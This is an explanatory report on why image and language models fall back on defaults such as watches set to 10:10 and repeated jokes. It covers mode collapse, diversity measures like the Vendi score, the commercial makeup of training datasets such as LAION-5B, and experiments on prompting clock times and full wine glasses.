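# Why Generative Models Fall Back on Stock Images and Stock Phrases

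## What it means for a generative model to have a default

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of images or texts and produces new ones on request. A request never specifies every detail, and these models tend to fill in the rest the same way each time.

Watches are the best-known example among images. Image generators usually draw a watch with its hands at 10:10, as advertisers have for decades, and many do so even when the request names another time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three clocks without naming a time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures.

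Language models have defaults too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for a joke about coffee five times and getting the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A companion blog shows Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which come from three different companies, all giving that joke.

### How a model arrives at an output

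A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the model draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent; at T = 2, roughly 47, 33 and 19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent. The ranking of the candidates stays the same at every temperature.

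Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this step, often dozens of times, until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the network uses at every step, which makes the picture more like the images that had similar captions in training. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

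Most diffusion models also use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With s above 1, the prompt counts for more than it would on its own, usually at some cost in variety.

A model's behavior also depends on how far its training has gone. A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training and commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning then uses judgments about which of two outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate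 reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model toward outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. Developers of image generators also optimize for human preference.

### Prior, conditioning, mode and default

The prior is how likely each output is under the model before the details of a request come in. Conditioning is the change that a prompt, a reference image or some other input makes to those likelihoods. Bayes' rule relates them. For an output x and a request c,

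p(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)

where p(x) is the prior and p(c | x) measures how well the request fits the output. Suppose that pictures of watches at 10:10 are 200 times as likely under the prior as pictures of watches at 2:35. The words "showing 2:35" then have to fit the 2:35 picture more than 200 times better before that picture becomes the likelier result. If the model has learned only a loose link between written times and hand positions, the words won't manage it, and 10:10 stays ahead. (The numbers are invented, and a neural network doesn't compute the two factors separately. The formula is still a good way to see how a model can respond to a request and yet not obey it.)

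A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, meaning an especially likely output or kind of output. A default is the output, or feature of an output, that a model produces most often when the request does not specify it. The definition includes features because two pictures of a watch almost never match pixel for pixel, even when the hands are in exactly the same position.

### Filling a gap, overriding a request, repeating, copying

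People complain about defaults under one heading when they have quite different things in mind.

The mildest kind of default fills a gap in the prompt. For example, according to *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), the prompt "a doctor" may consistently yield a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always yield a tall, tiered, white one. The paper calls such additions "attribute hallucination" and reserves "attribute misalignment" for a requested detail that the model renders wrongly. Filling a gap is not an error in itself, since a drawing of a watch with hands has to show some time.

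In the extreme case, the prompt contains terms the model can't interpret, so the model has to fill in nearly everything. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) analyzed more than 750,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found close look-alikes across unrelated prompts. The paper calls these pictures "default images", which is a narrower use of "default" than the one in this report.

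An override is more serious because the default appears even though the request specified something else. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured gap-filling and overriding in the same scenes. They wrote each scene three ways, with the attribute left open, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite one. The image generator Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every image they sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

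Their results also show that when a default is strong, failed requests tend to produce the default, which distinguishes an override from an ordinary failure to follow the prompt. In scenes where none of the open prompt's three images showed the stereotype, requests for either attribute succeeded only about 38 percent of the time. Most of the failures showed neither attribute, and just 2.8 percent of the images for the counter-stereotypical request showed the stereotype. In scenes where all three images showed it, requests that agreed with the stereotype succeeded 97 percent of the time and requests against it 54 percent, and 31 percent of the images for requests against it showed the stereotype. These rates don't apply to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues kept only the scenes that leaned toward the stereotype on Qwen-Image, 1,831 out of 4,705.

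A model can have a strong default and still do something else when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separately scores whether a model varies an attribute unprompted ("does it") and whether it can produce the attribute on request ("can it"). An older diffusion model, LDM2.1, generated refrigerators in few colors when the prompt named none, but did well when the prompt named a color. Other attributes were common under generic prompts but rare when a prompt asked for them by name. Neither score predicts the other, so the first alone doesn't show whether an explicit request overrides the default.

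Low variety can be seen only across a set of outputs, not in a single picture or joke. It often accompanies a default, but either can occur without the other. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 10:10 was the most common time on clocks drawn by the image generator Flux.1, but it appeared on only 26 percent of them. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has no variety, which is fine because the right amount of variety depends on how many good answers there are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats too much variety as a fault, as well as too little.

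A recurring pose is different from a copied image. A model that has memorized a training photograph can reproduce all of it, including the strap, background and lighting, while a recurring pose appears on otherwise different objects. Cazzaniga got hands at 10:10 on wristwatches, wall clocks and twin-bell alarm clocks. Cazzaniga also distinguishes the pose from the copying of a single image, and adds that the experiment measures how hard the pose is to change, not where it came from.

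### What "collapse" refers to

The term "mode collapse" predates chatbots and comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can do well by repeating a few convincing images, and whole regions of the training data are then missing from its output. Researchers have often tested for this by counting how many labeled categories still appear. That test is too lenient, because a network might draw all ten digits but each in only one handwriting. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) found that some GANs that cover every category of a dataset are still less varied than the dataset itself.

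For language models, "mode collapse" now usually means a narrowing after post-training, in which a few outputs take most of the probability although many others would be acceptable. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* also applies the term to images, listing "the Midjourney look" alongside "ChatGPTese". In a GAN, collapse means a loss of variety relative to the training data, whereas after post-training the comparison is with the base model or the range of good answers.

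An early use of the term "mode collapse" for language models is the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture. Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned relative, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", davinci gave varied answers, while text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive paragraph each time and often assigned its chosen tokens probabilities above 99 percent. For a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight lean toward 42, but the tuned model clearly preferred 97.

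Janus also tested whether tuning simply had the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text still followed the stock answer at first, but soon degenerated into word salad. Tuning had evidently changed the probabilities in a way that raising the temperature could not reverse.

The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF", which was wrong. Janus explained in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. According to a commenter who cited OpenAI's newly released description, the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later post, reported more collapse in that model than in one trained with RLHF. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly.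 The highly rated outputs came mostly from earlier trained models, and if any of those had been through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have passed on its effects.

The term "mode collapse" took a while to reach academic papers on language models. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) again borrowed it from GANs to describe repetitive stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, and knew of no earlier report in the literature.

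Mode collapse differs from model collapse, which happens over generations as developers train new models on the outputs of older ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe model collapse as a progressive loss of the tails, the unlikely ends of the distribution where rare content lies. A single model can show mode collapse without having been trained on an older model's outputs.

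### Measuring variety

The oldest measures are based on wording. The distinct n-gram score divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number. Long outputs inevitably repeat words, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for length.

Semantic diversity is how much outputs differ in meaning. To measure it, a separate model converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

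The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology, turns similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For n outputs, one writes all the pairwise similarities into an n-by-n table K, divides it by n, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the result, which add up to one and behave like the shares of species in a population. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

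It runs from 1, when all the outputs are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

This example uses four answers to a request for a pet. To keep the arithmetic simple, any two phrases for a dog have similarity 1, and phrases for different animals have similarity 0.

| Four outputs | Distinct word pairs | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a small dog" four times | 2 of 8 = 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
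| "a small dog" three times, "a grey parrot" | 4 of 8 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| "a small dog" twice, "a little hound", "a grey parrot" | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| "a small dog", "a grey parrot", "two green frogs", "one old horse" | 8 of 8 = 1.00 | 1 | 4 |

In a set of three dogs and a parrot, three of the six pairs match and three don't, so the mean distance is 0.50. The nonzero eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, their entropy is 0.562, and the exponential of 0.562 is 1.75. The result is a little under two because the set contains two kinds of answer and one is rarer than the other. Replacing one "small dog" with "little hound" raises the wording score by half and doesn't change either measure of meaning.

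That last effect shows up in real models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. On story prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a version tuned for reasoning, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across their tasks, the Vendi score dropped from about 3.4 to about 1.8, which means the 16 samples had less variety than two completely different answers would.

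The Vendi score distinguishes high levels of variety more clearly than mean distance does. For a large sample spread evenly over ten unrelated kinds of output, the mean distance is about 0.90 and the Vendi score is 10. With twenty kinds, the mean distance rises only to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles to 20. But the Vendi score doesn't reflect how good the outputs are, since four unrelated strings of gibberish would score a perfect 4, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a measure of quality. Teotia and colleagues object that pairwise similarity doesn't capture the kinds of variety that matter in the real world. For example, a hundred images of watches with different straps, dials and backgrounds could score well even if every watch showed 10:10.

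## Commercial conventions in the training data

The usual explanation for the 10:10 default is that image generators learned it from advertisements. Cazzaniga considers this plausible but did not test it. Testing it requires knowing how uniform watch photographs are and how many of them are in training datasets.

### Why watches in advertisements show 10:10

*Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) reports that watches in advertisements almost always showed 8:20 in the 1920s and 1930s, and that 10:10 became common in the 1950s. Brands switched at different times. The blog post *At 10:10, a Watch Smiles* traces Hamilton's preference for 10:10 back to at least 1926 and Rolex's consistent use of it to the early 1940s. In 1953, Timex still showed one model at 8:20 and another at 10:10.

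Some brands now specify the position of the hands to the second. According to Monochrome Watches' *The 10:10 Position of Hands is so Deeply Rooted in Watchmaking*, Rolex always shows 10:10:31, with the date on the 28th, and Omega shows 10:07:37. These small differences don't affect measurements of image generators, because Cazzaniga counted a clock as 10:10 if the minute hand pointed anywhere between 6 and 14 minutes. A few brands do depart from the convention, such as Oris at 7:53. A. Lange & Söhne uses 1:53, but that looks almost the same as 10:10 because the two hands have traded places.

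Online shops follow the convention too. In 2008 the New York Times checked the 100 best-selling men's dress watches on Amazon and found that 97 showed 10:10, according to *10:10*, a repost of the article.

There are several explanations for the choice. The hands are nearly symmetrical, they frame the logo below the 12, and they stay clear of the small dials that many watches have at 3 and 9. They also look a bit like a smile. The logo can't be the whole reason, since 8:20 leaves it uncovered as well. Scientific American's *Perfectly Timed Advertising* makes a similar objection: if the aim were to keep the hands off the logo, horizontal hands, as at 9:15 or 2:45, would do it even better. (They would cover the small dials, but plenty of watches don't have any.)

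Karim and colleagues tested whether the smile shape made by a watch's hands at 10:10 affects how people respond to the watch. They photographed 20 watches at 10:10, 11:30 and 8:20 and showed all 60 pictures to 46 people, who rated how much pleasure they felt at each picture and how likely they were to buy the watch. Pleasure was higher at 10:10 than at the other two times. The intention to buy was higher at 10:10 than at 11:30, but the difference between 10:10 and 8:20 just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). On average the participants didn't want to buy any of the watches, so 10:10 only made them less reluctant. None of them noticed that the watches showed just three different times.

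In a second experiment, 23 people compared the watches with drawings of faces. They saw a strong resemblance between 10:10 and a smile, and between 8:20 and a sad face. But 8:20 didn't make people feel worse than the neutral 11:30, as it should have if the resemblance explained the first result. Karim and colleagues mention that people may simply prefer lines that point upward. Familiarity may also play a part, since the participants had presumably seen 10:10 in advertisements for most of their lives. The experiment supports the advertisers' choice but doesn't settle why it works. For image generators, the reason matters less than the fact that sellers photograph very different watches with their hands in nearly the same place.

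### From shop pages to LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-documented large collection of captioned pictures for training image generators. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs of images and text. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on parts of it, and so did Midjourney, according to *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the dataset.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B*, a dataset of captioned images, without anyone choosing the pictures by hand. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive whose snapshots each cover around 3 billion web pages. They searched the code of those pages for image tags with alt text, a short description that a browser can show, or a screen reader can speak, in place of the picture. They used the alt text as the caption. They discarded captions of fewer than five characters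 and image files under 5 kilobytes.

Next they checked whether each caption matched its picture, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into comparable embeddings. They kept English pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28, and pairs in other languages with a similarity of at least 0.26. This step removed around 90 percent of the original 50 billion images.

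Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising the cutoff by just 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the dataset. They also found that the highest-scoring pairs tend to be pictures of text with captions that repeat the text. This could favor product photographs, since the brand name often appears on both the object and in the caption, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for watches.

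A handful of websites supplied a noticeable part of the dataset:

| Website | Pairs in LAION-5B | Share of the dataset | Where the alt text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | about 155 million | 2.6% | users, because Pinterest turns it into captions |
| Shopify (online shops) | about 140 million | 2.4% | sellers, with search engines in mind |
| SlidePlayer (presentations) | about 72 million | 1.2% | apparently the site's software, which copies text from the slides |

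These sites host many images and give them alt text, which fewer than 40 percent of images across the web have.

Sellers have a commercial reason to write alt text. A search engine can use it to index a page without analyzing the picture, so sellers fill it with words that shoppers might type. Buschek and Thorp conclude that LAION-5B reflects how search engines see the world more than how people do. *Gen4Gen* (2024) includes one such caption that begins with "ON SALE" and advertises a dollhouse hutch, and another that ends in the product code HOL770205. Shoppers might search for a watch by brand, size or strap, but they are unlikely to search by the time on its dial, so sellers have little reason to mention the time.

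### Whose taste shaped the aesthetic subsets

LAION also released subsets of pictures that a model had scored as attractive. LAION trained this model on top of CLIP using human ratings, then ran it on the 2.3 billion English pairs. Schuhmann and colleagues describe a subset of 120 million images. Buschek and Thorp describe a later subset of all 600 million images that scored 5 or higher. They report that Midjourney used it to make its output more appealing.

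The predictor was trained on very few people's preferences. Part of its training data was AI-generated pictures that members of online communities for image generators had rated from 1 to 10. The creators of that collection acknowledge that a "handful of users" submitted most of the ratings. Another part came from DPChallenge, a photography contest site where the 50 most active reviewers have written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who give a location, 95 percent live in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most are middle-aged hobby photographers from small American cities. The rest of the training data was 15,000 images of logos.

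The evidence that the aesthetic filter favored advertising is weak. The raters judged contest photographs and AI art, not product pictures. Some shop photographs did get through with high scores, since *Gen4Gen* took its sale listings from the pairs that scored as most aesthetic. It is unknown how many did, or whether the filter raised or lowered their share.

### How many training images show 10:10

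The share of shop photographs among pictures of watches matters more than Shopify's 2.4 percent share of the whole dataset, because a model asked for a watch draws mainly on what it learned from pictures of watches. Most pictures of sunsets or cats have nothing to do with shops, but pictures in which a wristwatch fills the frame probably often come from them.

Among the watch pictures in a dataset, 10:10 can be by far the most common time even if most of the pictures show other times. Suppose that shops supplied a tenth of the pictures and that 97 percent of those showed 10:10, as on Amazon. Suppose also that the remaining watches were spread evenly over the 720 possible times. (The one-tenth and the even spread are invented.) Out of 1,000 pictures, about 98 would show 10:10, and any other given time would appear only once or twice.

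The explanation is incomplete. By the same calculation, a model that reproduced this dataset faithfully would draw 10:10 only a tenth of the time, much less often than most of the generators that Cazzaniga tested. Either shops supply a much larger share of the watch pictures, or something later in the process, such as classifier-free guidance or preference tuning, strengthens the tendency.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the times shown on watches and clocks in LAION-5B or any other large dataset used to train image generators. Nor does anyone appear to have counted how full the wine glasses in training images are, though many generators have trouble filling a glass to the brim. Press accounts such as Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* rely instead on image searches for "watch", which return mostly watches set to 10:10. This is true of search results, but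 they may favor shops more than a training set does.

The closest thing to a count comes from research on teaching models to read clocks. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*, collected 12,483 photographs of clocks from seven sources, two of them large sets of web images with captions. They found so many clocks at 10:10, mostly from stock photos and product advertisements, that they kept only some of them. Even then, 1,759 pictures (14 percent) showed a time in the 10 o'clock hour, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if the hours were evenly spread. The least common hour, 6, had 754. The dataset includes more tower clocks (1,913) than wristwatches (1,238), so it is far from a collection of advertisements. These figures are strong evidence that 10:10 is overrepresented in web images, but they don't measure how overrepresented it was before the researchers removed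 some of those clocks. Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021), in *It's About Time*, had earlier labeled the time on more than 3,000 pictures of clocks from two standard image collections, but didn't publish a tally of the times.

One reason for the gap is that clock hands, unlike captions, can't easily be searched. Someone has to look at every picture, and until recently software was bad at reading clocks. The five general-purpose models that Choi and colleagues tried without special training read the full time correctly in only 1 to 6 percent of the test images. By October 2026, counting had become much more practical. Cazzaniga had two AI systems independently read thousands of generated dials, and they agreed on the category, such as "correct" or "10:10", for 96 percent of the dials in the main study. Both systems could still be wrong when they agree, and photographs from the web are harder to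 read than clean generated dials, but counting clock times in a sample of training images now looks feasible.

Better evidence exists for other features. Teotia and colleagues had access to a proprietary image generator whose training data they knew. They measured how varied the attributes of everyday objects were in the training images and in the model's pictures when the prompt left those attributes open. The correlation was 0.85, so when the training images of an object were lopsided, the model's defaults usually were too. In some cases, though, an attribute was better represented in the training images but the output was no more varied. The study covers one model and attributes such as color and material, so it supports the general mechanism but not the specific claim about clock hands.

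Web images of the same kind of object may not all look alike. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled photographs, by searching LAION's captions. Pictures within a category resembled one another much less in the LAION version than in the original. Still, pictures of watches could vary in other ways while most of them show 10:10.

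### What is known about newer models

LAION-5B is a useful example largely because it is open. Outsiders generally have no comparable inventory for the commercial generators of 2026, and users of the platforms that Cazzaniga tested can't see which exact version of a model they are using. These models presumably also learned from large numbers of web images, but the share of shop photographs in their data is unknown and may differ between developers, as may everything that happens after the data is collected. Some current models rarely draw 10:10 when the prompt leaves the time open, so the large number of 10:10 images on the web doesn't make that default inevitable.

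Some developers have replaced alt text with captions written by a model. *Lens* (2026) instructed a model to describe each of its image generator's training images in a paragraph of up to 500 words, covering the main objects, their attributes and number, how they relate to each other, and the background. The description was supposed to be accurate enough to reconstruct the picture. Replacing the alt text removes sale notices and product codes, but it doesn't change what the pictures show, and the instructions don't specifically ask for the time on a clock.

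### Rare things and rare combinations

Researchers have also studied how well models handle concepts that were rare in their training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) compared how often concepts occurred in several image-text datasets with how well models recognized or generated them. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency. If going from 1,000 examples of a concept to 10,000 brings a certain improvement, getting the same improvement again takes roughly 100,000 examples.

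Later studies moved from single concepts to combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

A value of zero means that the two appear together as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means that they do so less often. A pair does not get a negative value merely because one member is rare. When the researchers pasted a small picture of one object into a photograph of another that it seldom accompanied in the training captions, CLIP's accuracy in classifying the photographs fell by up to 10 percent.

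*DOS* (2025) reports that image generators often fail when a prompt asks for two objects that usually appear against different backgrounds. In the captions of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, such pairs occurred together significantly less often than pairs with similar backgrounds, and the paper attributes the failures at least partly to this. Complicated scenes are scarce in general, with over 63 percent of the captions containing fewer than three noun phrases.

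These findings partly fit the watch problem. Watches are common in the training data, but watches showing 2:35 are rare, so one would expect models to draw them less reliably. However, the two co-occurrence studies count words in captions, so they can't detect this imbalance when the captions don't mention the time.

### Commercial text in web corpora

Language models also learn from Common Crawl, and much of its text comes from sites that sell something. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, audited C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used text collections derived from Common Crawl. Annotators classified nearly 4,000 of the largest websites and a random sample of 2,000 others, and the researchers estimated how much of each collection's text came from each type of site.

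| Type of website (percent of tokens) | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization or personal site | 48.5 ± 13.3 | 57.3 ± 24.2 | 46.3 ± 14.2 |
| Blog | 23.2 ± 11.3 | 16.3 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 11.9 |
| E-commerce | 20.0 ± 17.8 | 32.6 ± 37.6 | 17.7 ± 19.1 |
| News | 11.5 ± 3.9 | 16.8 ± 10.8 | 22.9 ± 10.9 |

The types overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100. The best estimates for e-commerce are about a sixth to a third of the text, but the 95 percent intervals are wide and include zero in two of the three collections. The researchers had to extrapolate from a few thousand sites to between 16 and 45 million.

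Even an exact figure wouldn't equal the share of marketing copy. Online shops also publish customer reviews and return policies, and a law firm's or yoga studio's website counts as an organization's site even though most of it may be promotional. The audit also doesn't measure templates or repeated boilerplate. The makers of all three collections filtered out some duplicate and low-quality pages, which presumably removed some of this text.

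As with watches, a source's share of the whole collection is a poor guide to its influence on any one kind of request. Shops might supply a fifth of the text and nearly all of the product descriptions, but very few of the jokes. A language model asked for a product description therefore plausibly falls back on the habits of online sellers. The audit does not explain a stock joke about coffee in the same way.

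The commercial share may be growing. By April 2024, news sites accounting for nearly 45 percent of the news text in the audit's sample of large websites had told at least one major AI or archive crawler not to crawl any of their pages, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Many forums and social media sites had also restricted crawlers. Longpre and colleagues expect data collected by crawlers that obey these instructions to shift from news and forums toward the websites of organizations and shops.

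## Clocks, wine glasses and other requests that image generators override

Anyone can check whether a clock in a picture shows 2:35 by looking at the angles of its two hands, whereas people can disagree about whether a picture shows "a cozy kitchen". If the clock shows 10:10 instead, that suggests an override, while some other wrong time suggests an ordinary mistake. 2:35 shouldn't be any harder to draw than 10:10, because both need the same two hands on the same dial.

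Much of the early evidence was anecdotal. Popular Science quotes the artist Brian Moore, who used very specific prompts to ask an image generator for a clock at a particular time and still got "a lot of 10:10s". In October 2026, Cazzaniga measured how often this happens and what helps.

### Three clocks and four ways of asking

Cazzaniga ran the main study on Magnific, a platform that gives access to image generators from many companies. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or twin-bell alarm clocks. The requested times were 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and their order changed from round to round. The prompt described the scene, the lighting and even the length and thickness of the hands in the same words every time. Only the request about the time varied:

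- no mention of a time
- the three times in digits
- a description of the hands in words (for 2:35, an hour hand a little more than halfway between the 2 and the 3, and a minute hand on the 7)
- the same description plus a plain drawing of the three dials, with an instruction to take only the hand angles from it

All 52 models received the prompt without a time. The 20 current models (the latest generation of each provider's line) received all four versions in three rounds, for a total of nine pictures per model and version. Two of them don't accept a general reference image, so only 18 received the drawing. Cazzaniga always kept the first picture that came back.

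Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then read the dials. They were given copies with random file names and weren't told which generator had drawn a picture or which times the prompt had named. They reported where each hand pointed, and fixed rules turned the positions into a verdict. A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours, which allows for an hour hand that points straight at the nearest numeral. When the two models disagreed, a Google model cast a third vote, and Cazzaniga decided the few dials that were still unresolved. No person has yet checked a sample of the dials on which the first two models agreed.

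These are the results for the 20 current models:

| What the prompt contained | All three clocks correct | All three clocks at 10:10 | Single dials correct | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no time | – | 69% | – | 74% |
| times in digits | 34% | 21% | 43% | 25% |
| hands described in words | 30% | 18% | 46% | 22% |
| words plus a drawing | 75% | 2% | 83% | 5% |

Naming the time cuts the share of dials at 10:10 by about two thirds, but two thirds of the pictures still have at least one wrong clock. Describing the hands in words didn't measurably improve on giving the time in digits (a difference of −4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −10 to +1). Among the models that accept a drawing, adding one raised the share of fully correct pictures by 37 points over digits (95 percent interval from 28 to 45).

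When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 of the 540 dials were wrong or unreadable, and fewer than half of those, 136, showed 10:10 instead of the requested time. That is still far more than chance would produce, since the range that Cazzaniga counts as 10:10 covers only about 1 percent of the possible times. But another 123 dials showed an unrelated wrong time, and 26 had the right positions with the two hands swapped. Many models evidently have trouble placing clock hands, apart from any tendency toward 10:10.

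With digits, 28 percent of the wristwatch pictures were fully correct, compared with 42 percent of the wall clock pictures. This gap would make sense if the bias came from watch advertisements, but the experiment didn't test that, and watch dials may simply be harder to draw. With the drawing, wristwatches and wall clocks were almost equal, at 76 and 78 percent.

The pattern held when Cazzaniga repeated the experiment on a second platform, Higgsfield, with the 12 current models that both platforms offer. On Higgsfield, 54 percent of pictures were fully correct with digits, 50 percent with words and 81 percent with the drawing. These rates were higher than those for all 20 models because many of the models missing from Higgsfield are weak at this task. The same 12 models had scored 52, 45 and 80 percent on Magnific. Stricter tolerances (2.5 minutes and 0.3 hours) lowered the figures for the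 20 models to 19, 17 and 69 percent, which increased the drawing's advantage.

### Some models obey and some never do

If each dial had an independent 43 percent chance of being correct, all three would be correct in about 8 percent of pictures. The actual figure was 34 percent because the successes were concentrated in some models. Eight of the 20 models produced 59 of the 61 fully correct pictures with digits, and 11 models produced none.

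| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time given (of 27) | Fully correct with digits (of 9) | With words (of 9) | With words and drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
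| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time from text alone, on both platforms. Without the drawing, MAI Image 2.5 and two Flux.2 models (Pro and Max) set the hands to 10:10 on every clock. Adding the drawing fixed the problem completely for MAI Image 2.5 but only partly for the two Flux.2 models.

A model with a strong default doesn't necessarily override requests. Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 dials to 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, but it got all nine pictures right when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 by default but got no picture fully right from text. It drew the hands at the requested angles in 17 of 18 pictures when given the drawing on Higgsfield, so its difficulty seems to be in converting the written time to angles. Teotia and colleagues also found that what a model does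 unprompted is independent of what it can do on request, though for attributes such as color.

The 10:10 default hasn't weakened in newer models. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 69 percent of the current models' pictures and 62 percent of the older models'. One older model, GPT 1.5, set none of its nine dials to 10:10.

Nine pictures are too few to rank the models precisely. Nano Banana Pro, for example, got only 1 of 9 pictures fully right with the drawing on Magnific, but 8 of 18 on Higgsfield.

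### The right time in the wrong place

Before the main study, Cazzaniga tried an earlier version of the digits prompt once per scene on all 52 models. In six of the pictures, the requested time appeared as text on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10. In one picture by Seedream 4 4K, three watches display 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the small windows that normally show the date, but the hands on all three are at 10:10.

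In these pictures the request clearly reached the output, since the models reproduced "2:35" as text, but they didn't set the hands to that time. Cazzaniga suggests that the models have a weak link between a described arrangement and how to draw it, but a strong prior for the 10:10 pose. This fits the six pictures well, but they are only about 4 percent of the pilot, and most failures don't contain such a clue.

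The same idea could explain why the drawing worked, since it gives the model the angles directly. But some models also copied the drawing's look and produced flatter, simpler dials, which may be easier to draw correctly or easier for the AI readers to read. Cazzaniga didn't try a diagram without hands, or the drawing combined with digits, so the 75 percent includes every effect of attaching the picture. The study also used only three target times, one style of drawing and prompts in English.

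### The full wine glass

In early 2025 the best-known request of this kind was for a glass of wine filled to the brim. Users of OpenAI's forum collected failed attempts in a thread titled *Why Can’t ChatGPT*. DALL-E, then ChatGPT's image generator, kept drawing the wine well short of the rim, even after several corrections. The opening post linked the problem to David Hume's "missing shade of blue". Hume, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could still imagine the missing shade. The image generator had presumably been trained on many pictures of wine glasses and of full mugs, yet it couldn't combine the two.

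The usual explanation is that hardly anyone photographs a full wine glass. One participant in the forum thread pointed out that restaurants never fill wine glasses to the brim because drinkers would spill them, whereas mugs are usually full. The explanation is plausible but, like the one for watches, it is not backed by a count of the training images.

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a generator built into its GPT-4o model. Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) reported that a Reddit user had found it could draw a full wine glass. A participant in the forum thread later suggested closing it because the new model had resolved the issue.

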